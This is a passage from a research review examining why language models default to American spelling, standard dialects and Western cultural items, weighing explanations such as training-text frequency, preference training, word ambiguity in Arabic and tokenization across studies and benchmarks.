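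For British spelling, OLMo 2 7B scored 0.17 as a base model, 0.12 after fine-tuning and 0.06 after preference training. Preference training lowered the score in nine of the ten model families with public versions from each stage. This is better evidence than the change from base to fine-tuned model, because the prompt format stayed the same between fine-tuning and preference training. The drop after fine-tuning held for every prompt format in only three of the six families tested with multiple formats.

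So post-training can make a model return to American spelling even when the user writes British English. But it need not have this effect. GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.19 and 0.21, about as high as the most responsive open base models. Their developers' data or methods may have preserved the models' responsiveness to the user's spelling, but outside researchers can't check this without access to the base models.

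The score for African American English had less room to fall. When OLMo 2 7B continued the user's text, it scored only 0.02 before any post-training and near zero after fine-tuning. Pretraining seems to have set most of that default. This fits with *The Dialect Tax*, which reports that nine base models all predicted African American English less well than a Standard American version of the same text.

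### Whether raters penalise minority variants

Developers often train a reward model to imitate raters' judgements, then train the chatbot to get high scores from it. A reward model that scored minority variants lower would pass that preference on to the chatbot. *The Dialect Tax* tested ten reward models on reasoning problems written in both Standard American and African American English, with the same correct answer for both versions.

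Eight of the ten gave significantly different scores to the two versions, but the direction depended on the task. On average, algorithm problems scored higher in Standard American English, while logic and planning problems scored slightly higher in African American English. The differences were small. In one family of reward models, the average preference also reversed when the developers started from a post-trained model instead of a base model.

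In a second test, the reward models scored single words or word pieces as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Answers found only in the dialect texts scored higher than answers found only in the standard texts. But the answers from the standard texts included "Calculate" and "regardless", which are strange answers to that question, so the result may have little to do with dialect.

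Neither test shows how raters treat a full reply in a minority variety. The reasoning test varied the dialect of the question but kept the answer the same. Kou and colleagues cite earlier research that found a clearer bias against African American English in reward models.

They also searched the preference data with software, which found features of African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, in 0.81 per cent of the prompts for OLMo 2 7B and 0.64 per cent of those for Tülu 3, another open model. Even these figures are probably too high. When experts checked 18 requests that the software had flagged in a collection of real chatbot conversations, they confirmed only three.

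When OLMo prompts contained features of African American English, the preferred and rejected replies contained those features at almost the same rate, and 87 per cent of pairs were tied. Preference training on this data therefore put almost no direct pressure on the model to avoid the dialect. It could still have moved the model towards standard English by rewarding the general style of the preferred replies.

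Even so, preference training affected varieties differently. Kou and colleagues measured how it changed the probabilities of replies that matched the user's variety and replies that did not. After they adjusted for each reply's earlier probability, the change favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten model families. Prestige could explain this, but so could the difference between changing spelling and changing grammar or vocabulary. The base models already responded more to British spelling than to the other varieties, so preference training did not create the ranking.

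### What happens when the judgements change

To test whether preferences can change a default, Kou and colleagues repeated preference training on OLMo 2 1B with 120,000 of the model's original preference pairs and added new ones. In each new pair, the request was in African American English or Singlish, and the preferred reply was a dialect version of the rejected one. They then tested the model on dialect features that the new pairs did not contain.

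Adding 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 dialect pairs made no detectable difference compared with adding as many standard English pairs. Adding 60,000, a third of the total, raised the score in all four training runs, by between 0.02 and 0.09, but the models also used dialect features in replies to people who had written in standard English. Judgements about dialect can therefore change a model's replies. But the natural share of dialect prompts is under 1 per cent, so the original data probably contained far too few of these judgements to have had much effect.

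Kou and colleagues also made pairs that discouraged the model from exaggerating the dialect or using it with speakers of standard English. These pairs raised the score by 0.17, and the model used almost no dialect in replies to standard English. On the larger Qwen3-8B, the gain was only 0.02.

Fine-tuning OLMo 2 1B on the dialect replies, instead of training it to prefer them, left the score unchanged. This is weak evidence that preference judgements matter more than example replies, because it comes from a single run and the model then went through preference training on standard English, which could have erased what it had learned. In the Japan study, by contrast, the largest changes came with fine-tuning. Choosing a country and adopting a user's grammar may depend on different parts of post-training.

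Nobody seems to have made the most useful count for British and American spelling, which is how often raters choose an answer with "color" over one with "colour". Nayeem and Rafiei found an American majority in public post-training data. That majority would push the model towards American spelling where it comes from example answers, but not where it comes from preferred and rejected answers that are equally American. If raters chose "color" much more than half the time between answers of similar quality, their judgements would themselves favour American spelling. If they chose it about half the time, the example answers would be the more likely source of any preference that post-training added.

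## Word meaning and word splitting as the cause

Results from Arabic seem to contradict the assumption, shared by the explanations so far, that occurring more often in the training text helps a variant or at least does it no harm. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, found that models handled Arab dishes, names and places best when the words for them occurred roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times in a web corpus, and worse when the words occurred more than a million times. Naous and Xu argue that some of the apparent preference for Western culture comes from the Arabic language, in which many names are also ordinary words.

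### Arab and Western items in two languages

The CAMeL-2 benchmark lists 58,086 dishes, drinks, places, first names, authors, sports clubs and places of worship associated with Arab or Western culture. It also has 367 contexts, which are social media posts with one such item removed. Every item and context exists in both Arabic and English, so a difference in results between the languages cannot come from the subject matter.

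One test uses contexts that only an Arab item fits, such as a post about cooking an Arab lunch. The Cultural Bias Score (CBS) is the percentage of comparisons in which the model gives a Western item a higher probability than the Arab one. For an Arab item *a*, *K* contexts and *M* Western items, it is

CBS(*a*) = 100 × (number of comparisons that a Western item wins) / (*K* × *M*).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives the rice dish makloube a probability of 0.004 in one context, and gives lasagna 0.006, pizza 0.003 and goulash 0.001. One of the three Western dishes is more probable than makloube. If two of the three are more probable in a second context, makloube's score is 3/6, or 50 per cent. The score depends only on which dish is more probable, not by how much. Because the contexts point to Arab culture, the score is not a strict test of cultural defaults.

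Scores were lower (better) in English than in Arabic for nearly all models and types of item. In English they fell to between 15 and 30 per cent for names and places, though scores for dishes and drinks were poor in both languages. A simple frequency explanation predicts the reverse, because Arab items surely make up a larger share of Arabic text than of English text.

In the other test, the model reads a text and copies out the item the text mentions. The table shows Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy in per cent. The gap is the Western figure minus the Arab one, in percentage points.

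| Type of item | Arab items, in Arabic | Western items, in Arabic | Gap in Arabic | Gap in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7 | 95.6 | 14.9 | 1.3 |
| Women's names | 63.4 | 77.4 | 14.0 | −0.7 |
| Sports clubs | 68.6 | 79.0 | 10.4 | 3.3 |
| Men's names | 75.5 | 76.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Dishes | 84.1 | 84.7 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Places of worship | 82.5 | 83.0 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| Authors | 92.6 | 90.3 | −2.3 | 0.2 |
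| Drinks | 82.7 | 78.2 | −4.5 | −1.4 |

In Arabic, the gap between Llama's recognition of Western and Arab items was large for only three of the eight types, and AceGPT v2, a version of Llama with extra training on Arabic, did better on the Arab items for four. Naous and Xu therefore overstate the result when they write that models are consistently better at recognising Western items in Arabic.

The gap for places is the most consistent, and the choice of places may explain part of it. Most of the Arab places come from OpenStreetMap and include villages and neighbourhoods, while the Western ones come from Wikidata, which probably favours better-known places. However, the same places produced almost no gap in English. Llama's English scores were too close to 100 per cent to leave much room for a gap, but Aya 23, which scored 90 and 93 per cent in English, also had a much smaller gap in English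 (2.6 points) than in Arabic (10.5).

### The fall at high frequency

The developers of these models have not published their training data, so Naous and Xu counted how often each item appears in mC4, a public collection of web pages in many languages, and grouped the items by powers of ten. Models often did poorly on items with fewer than ten occurrences, improved up to the middle of the range, and did worse again above a million occurrences. This drop was steeper in Arabic than in English. The CBS showed the same pattern, with models preferring Western words most often when the Arab alternatives were the most frequent ones.

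Using mC4 as a stand-in probably does little harm, because a word that occurs millions of times in one large web corpus is unlikely to be rare in another. A bigger problem is that the program counted strings of letters regardless of meaning. In Arabic, "makloube" also means "flipped", so every mention of a flipped car or table adds to the count for the dish. Naous and Xu also do not mention excluding matches inside longer words, and such matches would inflate the counts of short names. Items counted more than a million times are therefore probably mostly common words that also name a place, a person or a dish, so the result does not show that writing more about a dish makes models worse at handling it.

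### Words with several meanings

Naous and Xu's main explanation is that such a word appears in the training data mostly in its everyday meaning, so the model fails to recognise it as a name. In their example, a model asked to identify the dish in a text finds "Makloube" in English but misses it in Arabic. It finds lasagna in both languages, because a Western word spelled in Arabic letters rarely matches an existing Arabic word.

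English also has capital letters, which distinguish the name Mark from the verb "mark", while Arabic has none. Naous and Xu used entropy to measure how varied the grammatical roles of common items were, and found 0.80 bits in Arabic, 0.27 in English without capitals and 0.10 in English with them. Capital letters therefore account for less than a quarter of the difference between the languages.

To test the effect on accuracy, they took the 100 most frequent places in each Arab country and used a dictionary to find which names had other meanings. Models with about 70 billion parameters barely reached 70 per cent on the ambiguous names, while most models came close to 90 per cent on the others. Llama's accuracy dropped to between 40 and 60 per cent in the countries with the most ambiguous names. Llama was most accurate for the Comoros, where place names come from Comorian and seldom match Arabic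 words.

However, the ambiguous places are probably also more obscure than the unambiguous ones, which could account for some of the 20 points. A village whose name is a common adjective can enter the top 100 even if hardly anyone writes about the village, whereas a place whose name has no other meaning gets there only if people mention it often.

Western names that look like Arabic words would be a better test. If ambiguity is the cause, models should do badly on these names too. In Arabic, "Ben" can be spelled like the word for "son of", and "Yvonne" like "iPhone". Naous and Xu mention these cases but did not test them.

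Confusion of this kind may not be limited to Arabic. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, mineral or other non-human thing. The models detected these names 20 to 40 per cent less often than popular American first names. But most of these names are also rare, so the comparison has the same weakness.

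### Counting meanings instead of strings

The frequency explanation can accommodate the fall at high frequency if researchers count meanings. Zhou, An and colleagues (2025), in *DialectGen*, did this for English dialects. They studied image and video generators, but their two measures apply equally well to text:

- Pairwise Dialect Share is for words with one meaning. It divides the occurrences of a dialect word, such as Indian English "brinjal", by the occurrences of that word and its standard equivalent, "eggplant", together. This is the dialect word's text share.
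- Dialect Sense Rate is for words with several meanings, such as "whip", which can mean a car in African American English. Zhou and colleagues labelled examples by hand and calculated how often the word had its dialect meaning.

The table gives both measures for mC4 as percentages. The last column shows how much worse the video generator Wan 2.1 matched short prompts when they contained a dialect word. Wan 2.1's text encoder was trained on mC4.

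| Dialect | Pairwise Dialect Share | Dialect Sense Rate | Fall in Wan 2.1's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| British | 29 | 15 | 31 |
| Singaporean | 5 | 0 | 55 |
| African American | 3 | 1 | 53 |
| Indian | 2 | 0 | 53 |
| Chicano | 1 | 0 | 44 |

British English has by far the highest shares and the smallest fall, as the frequency explanation predicts. The pattern does not hold among the other four dialects, where Chicano English has the lowest share but the smallest fall. With only five dialects, this is weak support for the frequency explanation.

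Applying the same approach to Arabic could reverse which of two dishes appears more frequent. Suppose, with invented figures, that the word "makloube" occurs 2,000,000 times in a corpus but refers to the dish only 20,000 times, while "lasagna" occurs 50,000 times and always refers to the dish. Makloube then makes up 98 per cent of the two words' combined occurrences but only 29 per cent of the references to the dishes, so a model that preferred lasagna would be following frequency after all.

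When a model reads "makloube" instead of writing it, the proportion that matters is the share of the word's occurrences that refer to food. That share is only 1 per cent, so a model that relied on the word's usual meaning would not recognise the dish. In *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*, Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026) found that models rely on the usual meaning in this way with "may" and "must". In mostly written American English, "may" expresses possibility 83 per cent of the time and permission or ability 17 per cent. The researchers compared a model's internal representation of the word with its average representation for each meaning. For sentences without context, this method identified 99 per cent of the possibility uses in Pythia 6.9B but only 27 per cent of the others. On a separate set of sentences with a helpful context, it identified at least 90 per cent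 of both.

Nobody seems to have counted the items in CAMeL-2 by meaning. Such a count would also let researchers test whether ambiguity itself matters, by comparing ambiguous and unambiguous dishes that occur *as dishes* equally often. The frequency of the meaning would be a sufficient explanation if models handled both equally well, but if they did worse on the ambiguous dishes, the other meaning would be lowering their performance somewhat. In the invented example, makloube occurs as a dish 20,000 times, well within the range where models did best, so rarity as a dish would not explain a failure to recognise it.

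Ambiguity is a less convincing explanation for the CBS. The probability that the next word is "makloube" is the sum of the probabilities of all its meanings, so an extra meaning should not lower it. If people often write "I cooked makloube", a well-trained model should learn this even if they also often write about flipped cars. The poor scores of very frequent Arab words therefore suggest either that people rarely use them as names in such contexts, or that the models have not learned to distinguish their meanings.

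The second problem should shrink as models improve. In Naous and Xu's tests, larger models did better on both ambiguous and unambiguous places. *Inspicio* (2026) reports that larger models are better at telling word meanings apart, although even the strongest make mistakes with rare meanings. The newest model Naous and Xu tested dates from December 2024, so the gaps are probably smaller today.

### Other languages in Arabic script

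Persian, Urdu, Pashto and Kurdish also use Arabic script, which gives a multilingual model more chances to confuse words. The name of the Moroccan town Ouazzane, for instance, is also a Persian word for "weight". Naous and Xu counted how often each Arab item occurred in the mC4 text for these languages and Tajik. Models generally did worse on items with higher counts, especially places and dishes. The effect was weaker for first names, perhaps because speakers of the other languages use many of the same names.

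But Persian and Urdu have borrowed heavily from Arabic, so a string that is common in Persian is often an ordinary word in Arabic too. The correlation could come entirely from the Arabic meanings of these strings. Comparing items that are equally common in Arabic but differ in how common they are in Persian would help separate the two causes.

Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) directly tested the effect of shared tokens in *False Friends Are Not Foes*. They trained 24 small models, each on English and one other language, and controlled which tokens the two languages shared. When English and Arabic shared only the tokens whose meanings differed most, the model represented a token's English and Arabic uses as more alike, which is the sort of confusion that Naous and Xu propose.

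Sharing tokens still helped overall. Kallini and colleagues trained the models in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them in Arabic. Accuracy was 33 per cent with no shared tokens, the same as guessing. It was 49 per cent when the languages shared the tokens with different meanings, and 61 per cent when they shared those with similar meanings. The test did not involve names, so shared script could still cause errors about particular places and dishes.

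### Frequent words stored as one token

Naous and Xu's last explanation concerns the tokenizer. Most tokenizers start with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merge common sequences, so a frequent word ends up as one token and a rare word as several. Models did worst on Arab place names that were a single token, especially those with several meanings, and better on names split into more tokens. The effect was clearest in ARBERT, which was trained only on Arabic, so it cannot come only from other languages written in Arabic script.

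Splitting a word into several tokens would not obviously help a model tell its meanings apart. If a tokenizer splits "makloube" into two pieces, the dish and the adjective are still the same two pieces, and the model still needs context to distinguish them. The number of tokens may simply indicate how common the word is. *Polysemy and brevity versus frequency in language* (2019) describes the long-known tendencies of frequent words to have more meanings and to be shorter. One-token place names are therefore likely to be frequent, short and ambiguous.

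Researchers could still separate a word's frequency from its number of meanings. According to *Accurate and Efficient Statistical Testing for Word Semantic Breadth* (2026), the link between the two is reliable for averages over many words but not for individual words. There should therefore be enough frequent words with one meaning, and rarer words with several, to compare.

Naous and Xu also found that models with very large Arabic vocabularies did worse than models with medium-sized ones on one-token items. This is weaker evidence, because the models also differ in design, size and training text.

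*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on single tokens. A tokenizer adds word pieces to its vocabulary in ranked order and stops at an arbitrary point, for example after 32,000. Pieces just before and just after the cut-off should be very similar, except that only the first group get their own token. Lesci and colleagues compared the two groups in English models they had trained themselves. Having its own token made a piece about 17 times as probable in a model with 57 million parameters, and about 2.7 times as probable in one with 850 million.

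Storing a word as one token should help that word when a model writes. This would put British words at a disadvantage, because most tokenizers split them into more pieces than American ones. It would also favour the most frequent Arab words in the CBS, yet those words scored worst. Single-token storage is therefore unlikely to have caused their poor scores, though it might still make a word harder to recognise as a name when the model reads it.

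### Nine Asian languages

Naous, Savit and colleagues (2025), in *Camellia*, repeated the main tests with four models in nine languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Vietnamese, Urdu and Hindi. They found little sign of the Arabic pattern. In contexts that only a local item fits, the CBS was mostly between 30 and 40 per cent, so the models usually favoured the local item. The CBS was generally higher in English, mostly between 40 and 70 per cent, whereas models had favoured Arab items more in English than in Arabic. The frequency explanation predicts the Asian result, since English text presumably mentions Western items more often than text in Asian languages does.

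*Camellia* also includes contexts that suit any culture, which come closer to testing defaults. Scores in these contexts were only slightly higher than in the local contexts. The models therefore probably still favoured local items in many of these languages, but cultural cues had little effect on their choices.

When models had to copy an item from a text, they were usually more accurate with local items than with Western ones. In Japanese, Qwen 2.5 was 19 points more accurate with local items. The main exceptions were Vietnamese and Urdu, in which Llama and Qwen did better on Western items, by about 14 and 5 points.

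These exceptions only partly fit Naous and Xu's explanations. Japanese, Chinese and Hindi have no capital letters, and many Chinese names consist of characters that are also ordinary words, yet local items had no consistent disadvantage in these languages. Vietnamese does have capital letters. Urdu uses Arabic script, so models could confuse it with other languages, but Gemma 3 did 21 points better on local items in Urdu. But Naous and colleagues did not sort the items by frequency or number of meanings, so individual ambiguous words may still cause the same trouble as in Arabic.

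Qwen's tokenizer has more tokens in Chinese, Japanese and Korean script than Llama's, and Qwen had the lower CBS in those languages. Llama had better coverage and the lower CBS in Hindi, Marathi, Urdu and Vietnamese. But developers usually build a tokenizer from text like the model's training data, so a tokenizer with many Korean tokens probably belongs to a model trained on a lot of Korean text. The lower CBS may therefore come from the amount of training text in a language rather than how the tokenizer splits it.

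## Whether the model lacks the minority variant or ranks it lower

Anyone who wants to correct a default has to know whether the model lacks the minority variant or ranks it lower, because only a model that lacks the variant needs more text containing it.

A model may give a minority variant a low probability because it never learned the variant or because it ranks the variant below others. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested models on pairs of sentences, only one of which was grammatical. Rare words made the sentences far less probable, but in seven models they lowered the rate of choosing the grammatical sentence by only about 1 to 3 percentage points. A model can therefore handle a word correctly while seldom producing it. To show that a model has learned a variant, researchers need to compare the variant with something the model cannot have learned.

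### Cairene, Sa'idi and a meaningless form

*Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (Eida, Dolan and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for two dialects of Egyptian Arabic. Cairene, the dialect of educated people in Cairo, has the most prestige. Sa'idi, from the south of the country, has about 30 million speakers (Eida and Habash, 2025, *Beyond Cairo*), but they are often stereotyped as rural and uneducated.

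Eida and colleagues took sentences from a collection of Sa'idi literature and replaced a Sa'idi feature with its Cairene equivalent. This gave them 134 minimal pairs, most of which differ in a single feature. They then wrote a third version of each sentence with a meaningless form in the same place.

One of the sentences means "In my next letters I'll tell you and explain". The Cairene version marks the future by putting the letter *h* before the verb, and the Sa'idi version uses the letter *ʿayn*. The meaningless version uses *d*, which does not mark the future in Arabic dialects. The rest of the sentence stays the same. For each version, the researchers computed

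score = (1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(token | earlier tokens),

where *n* is the length of the sentence. Suppose, with invented figures, that the Cairene version scores −4.0, the Sa'idi version −4.3 and the meaningless one −5.1. The model then ranks Cairene first, but it also distinguishes the Sa'idi form from nonsense.

Cairene forms ranked first about 80 per cent of the time in four of the five models. These were Jasmine, which was trained only on Arabic; two versions of the Arabic-English model Jais; and Nile-Chat, which had extra training on Egyptian Arabic. The meaningless form ranked first about 2 per cent of the time. When the Cairene form ranked first, the Sa'idi form ranked above the meaningless one about 90 per cent of the time. So these models mostly ranked Sa'idi forms below Cairene ones but still distinguished them from meaningless forms.

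The fifth model, Llama 3.1-8B, ranked the Cairene form first only about 50 per cent of the time and the meaningless form first 11 per cent, which leaves about 39 per cent for Sa'idi. With 134 pairs, chance could easily produce a gap of that size between the two dialects. Llama may be less biased, or it may just have learned less Egyptian Arabic, since it ranked the meaningless form first more often than the other models did.

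Dividing log probability by token count could distort some of these rankings. If a Cairene sentence has 10 tokens and a total log probability of −40, it scores −4.0. A Sa'idi version with 11 tokens and a total of −43 scores −3.9 and ranks higher, even though it is about 20 times less probable. If tokenizers split Sa'idi forms into more pieces, as seems likely, the study may understate the preference for Cairene. Nayeem and Rafiei avoided this problem by using only pairs with equal token counts.

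### What beating nonsense shows

Comparing Sa'idi forms with the meaningless forms is a weak test, because many of the meaningless forms are random strings of letters and a model should rank almost any real Arabic word above them. Some Sa'idi forms also occur in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, or in dialects outside Egypt. The table gives four features from the study's list.

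| Meaning | Cairene | Sa'idi | Modern Standard Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| "will" | *h-* | *ʿ-* | *sa-* or *sawfa* |
| "I" | *ana* | *ani* | *ana* |
| "how" | *izzay* | *kef* | *kayfa*, spelled like the Sa'idi form |
| "where" | *fen* | *wen* | *ayna* |

A model could learn the Sa'idi spelling of "how" without reading any Sa'idi. Ranking that spelling above a nonsense form therefore shows that the model has learned the spelling, or something that looks like it, but not that it associates the spelling with Sa'idi. A harder test would compare a Sa'idi form with an equally common form from, say, Moroccan Arabic, both placed in a Sa'idi sentence. A model that has learned Sa'idi should rank the Sa'idi form higher.

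Eida and colleagues also argue that the preference for Cairene must be strong because it appears even in otherwise Sa'idi sentences. But in two of the four sample sentences they print, the Sa'idi version contains another word that their own list classes as Cairene, the spelling of "this" in one and the negation in the other. These words may make the model more likely to favor Cairene in the rest of the sentence.

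### The effect on exam questions

Eida and colleagues then put the same kinds of features into three multiple-choice exams, one in Modern Standard Arabic and two in Egyptian Arabic, and tested Jais 2, Llama and Nile-Chat. Using one Sa'idi feature instead of its Cairene equivalent changed accuracy by between +0.1 and −1.7 percentage points. Using two or more lowered it by 0.8 to 3.9 points. Jais 2 lost accuracy most consistently, while many of the differences for the other two models could be due to chance.

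The paper also reports a much larger figure, but most of it comes from Nile-Chat often changing its answer when the wording changes. Of the questions the model answered correctly in Cairene, it got up to 35 per cent wrong in Sa'idi, but the reverse figure is about 30 per cent. On the standard Arabic exam, it answered roughly 1,300 questions correctly only in Cairene and 1,200 only in Sa'idi.

The exams are also a weak test of whether models understand Sa'idi. In the standard Arabic exam, 72 per cent of the single-feature changes only shortened "in" or "on" to one letter. A model can usually answer a question without those words, and even replacing a single feature with a meaningless form lowered scores by only about 1 to 4 points.

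### Frequency or prestige

The Cairene forms are probably more common in the training text, and they also have more prestige, so the study cannot show whether frequency or prestige produces the preference. Eida and colleagues attribute it to the scarcity of Sa'idi text. Earlier research supports the claim that such text is scarce, but Eida and colleagues did not count the forms in any model's training data. The same difficulty arises with the high castes in GPT-4's stories.

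In a base model, prestige may not be a rival explanation to frequency. Pretraining uses only text, so prestige has to act through text, most obviously by affecting who writes and how much. Eida and colleagues suggest that speakers of marginalised dialects may avoid using them online. In that case, prestige causes the difference in frequency, which causes the model's preference. Prestige would be a separate cause only if the model favoured the prestigious form by more than its frequency in similar text could explain. That could happen in post-training, if raters reward forms that sound educated.

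To separate the effects of frequency and prestige, researchers need pairs in which the more prestigious form is rarer. They could find these pairs by counting both forms in the training corpus and asking Egyptians which sounds more educated, then score the sentences as before. The model should favour the common form if frequency explains its preference, and the rarer form if prestige does.

The words for "where" might be such a pair. Sa'idi *wen* is also the usual word in the Levant and the Gulf, so it is probably more common in Arabic text overall than Cairene *fen*, which has more prestige in Egypt. Frequency would be the better explanation if a model favoured *wen* in Egyptian sentences, but a preference for *fen* would be ambiguous, because *fen* is probably more common in Egyptian text. The best pairs would have a prestigious form that is rarer both in Egyptian text and in Arabic text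 overall, and there may not be many. "How" would not work, because the Sa'idi spelling has the prestige of the standard language.

Two other results give some evidence against the prestige explanation. Eida and colleagues compared whole sentences in Modern Standard Arabic with translations by people from Cairo, Alexandria and Aswan, a southern city. The standard version ranked first most often, but Aswan came next, ahead of Alexandria and Cairo. If prestige determined the ranking, Cairo should have come ahead of Aswan. But the translations differ in many words at once, and the Aswan translators may have written closer to the standard.

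Nile-Chat favoured Egyptian Arabic over Modern Standard Arabic, the reverse of the other four models. Shang, Abdine and colleagues (*Nile-Chat*, 2025) built it by training Google's Gemma 3 further on about 1.15 billion words of Egyptian Arabic, mostly transcripts of audio and video. This extra text increased the model's exposure to Egyptian forms but presumably did little to change the prestige of the standard language, so the frequency explanation predicts the reversal. The evidence would be stronger if Eida and colleagues had also tested Gemma 3, which may already have differed from the other models.

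Evidence from English has the same confound. Kou and colleagues used studies of people's attitudes to rank varieties of English by prestige, with British English at the top. The higher the user's variety ranked, the more closely replies from the base version of OLMo 2 7B tended to match it, with a correlation of 0.78. But British spelling is also much more common in text than written Singlish or African American English.

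### Getting the variant out of the model

Asking a model to use a variant tests more directly whether it has learned it. When Kou and colleagues told OLMo 2 7B to reply in the user's variety, it used features of African American English at 57 per cent of their rate in authentic text, compared with under 1 per cent without the instruction. Tülu 3 8B behaved similarly, and Olmo 3 7B reached 41 per cent on request. These models had clearly learned many of the features. The rates don't measure how well the models used them, though, and requests to imitate a dialect can lead to stereotypes.

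*AL-QASIDA* (2024) reports a similar gap for Arabic. Models understood dialects better than they wrote them, and a few examples in the prompt improved their writing.

Veselovsky and colleagues found that adjusting the model's internal activity can have a similar effect. They gave Gemma 2 9B questions with one American and one local answer, such as an American city and a Turkish one. On the city questions, the model chose the local answer 43 per cent of the time when the prompt didn't state a country, and every time when it included a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". Using only questions about people's names, they then calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity with and without such a sentence. Adding this difference to the model's activity while it answered the city questions raised the local share from 43 to 67 per cent.

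An adjustment based on names can hardly have taught the model about cities, so it must have drawn on something the model had already learned. To check whether the adjustment only pushed the model away from American answers, Veselovsky and colleagues tested it with options from several cultures and saw a similar improvement. The adjustment also produced more varied and less stereotyped stories than stating the country did.

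*Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?* (Sallouh, Popovič and Färber, 2026) found no sign that models convert dialects into the standard language internally, which might explain why they default to it. The study compared models' internal representations of the same travel sentences in 25 dialects and the standard. If the standard were a common reference point, words from the dialects should have resembled it especially strongly. Instead, the resemblance was spread almost evenly across the 26 varieties, at about 1/26 each. The dialects overlapped heavily, but a simple classifier could still tell them apart better than chance.

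The models therefore kept some information about the dialect of the text they were given, though this doesn't show that they could write in that dialect. One remaining explanation, which Sallouh and colleagues mention, is that dialects have no standard spelling. If the probability of a common dialect word is split among several spellings, a model that picks the most likely spelling may still write the standard word.

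### Gods and heroes in 18 models

The broadest claim that models know more about minority cultures than they express comes from Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*. They chose 27 roles from mythology, such as the sun god, and found the figure who fills each role in ten traditions, including Greek, Finnish, Chinese and Egyptian. They then tested 18 open models in three ways:

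- **Reading the culture from inside the model.** The model read a sentence with the figure's name and role but no mention of the culture. A simple classifier, called a linear probe, then tried to identify the culture from the model's internal activity. At the best layer, it was right 79 per cent of the time on average.
- **Choosing the name.** The model saw the ten figures who fill the same role and had to pick the one from the stated culture. It was right 67 per cent of the time.
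- **Producing the name.** The model had to give the name without any options, and succeeded only 26 per cent of the time.

Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the models represent the cultural distinctions but lose them when generating an answer. The comparison does not fully support this, because the three tests require different knowledge. The probe worked on sentences that already contained the name, and the spelling of the name alone identified the culture 60 per cent of the time. In the multiple-choice test, a model could pick Ukko for the Finnish sky god just by recognising a Finnish name. To produce "Ukko", it must also have learned which Finnish god has that role. A model that had never learned this would do well on the probe and the multiple-choice test but fail to produce the name. Adding other Finnish gods to the options would show how often this happens.

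The wrong answers tended to be refusals, vague replies or other figures from the right tradition, so they also don't look like a general default to Greece or Rome. When a model got the same question wrong in all five wordings, its answers rarely began with the same word, which looks more like guessing than a strong preference for one wrong answer. Roman mythology was an exception in the multiple-choice test, where 49 per cent of the errors were the Greek counterpart.

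Changing the language of the question gives better evidence that the models contain knowledge that does not appear in their answers. Questions in Chinese and Finnish recovered 6 or 7 percentage points more of those cultures' names than questions in English did, while English was much better for Greek and Egyptian names. Counting a name as known if the model gave it in either language raised the total by 8 points over the better single language. Asking more questions in English did not explain the gain. The model therefore contained those extra names, but they are a small part of what it failed to produce.

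### Cultures the model knows little about

Models seem to know little about some cultures. Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Entangled in Representations*, studied three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They took the internal activity behind a model's answer to a cultural question and inserted it into a second prompt, which made the model list related items. For Assam, Azerbaijan and Ethiopia, the lists were short and overlapped little with other cultures' distinctive items. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models knew too little about these cultures to confuse them with others.

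Yu and colleagues also gave the models multiple-choice questions whose wrong options were correct for other countries. Accuracy was lower for cultures whose main language has few digital resources. On questions about these cultures, Llama chose the answer from a high-resource culture 21 per cent of the time and each of the other wrong answers 19 per cent. The difference was not significant, which Yu and colleagues treat as a sign of missing knowledge. But across all cultures the figures were 19 and 18 per cent, and that smaller gap was significant. The result for low-resource cultures may therefore reflect the smaller number of questions, since only four of the 14 cultures were low-resource. The lower accuracy is better evidence that the models lack knowledge, and more training text may be necessary for these cultures.

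## How the test itself can produce a default

Part of a measured default may come from the test rather than the model. For example, DiAlign may misclassify short answers as American, and an instruction to choose a place may have made chatbots more likely to name Japan. A default may also be a reasonable guess about who is asking. If someone asks in English for the emergency phone number without saying where they are, "911" is a sensible answer regardless of how many web pages mention it.

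### How ten answers become a point on a map

Many studies measure a model's culture by giving it a survey written for people. A common choice is the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which places countries according to their people's answers to ten questions. The questions cover happiness, trust, respect for authority, petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, political priorities and the qualities that children should learn. Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, describe how a model gets a place on the same map:

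1. Ask the model each question with a fixed set of possible answers, and turn its choices into ten numbers.
2. From each number, subtract the average human answer, then divide by the standard deviation of the human answers.
3. Multiply the ten results by a set of weights and add them up to get *s*₁, then do the same with other weights to get *s*₂. The weights come from principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sums that capture most of the variation in people's answers.
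4. Rescale the sums to fit the published map: *x* = 1.81 *s*₁ + 0.38 and *y* = 1.61 *s*₂ − 0.01.

A high *x* means a society values self-expression, including tolerance and political participation, over economic and physical security. A high *y* means it is secular rather than traditional.

A model can score further from the mean than any real country, because a country's score averages many people's answers, while a model may give the same extreme answer every time. Suppose, with invented figures, that countries' average ratings of how justifiable homosexuality is have a mean of 4 out of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. A tolerant country with an average of 7 is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, while a model that always answers 10 is 3 standard deviations above it.

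Tao and colleagues (2024) placed five GPT models on the map, found them near English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and attributed this to the training data. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the test with twelve models, ten of which answered enough questions to be placed. The table gives the positions of those ten for a neutral-toned prompt.

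| Model | Developer's country | *x* (self-expression) | *y* (secular) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o mini | United States | 6.05 | −1.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 |
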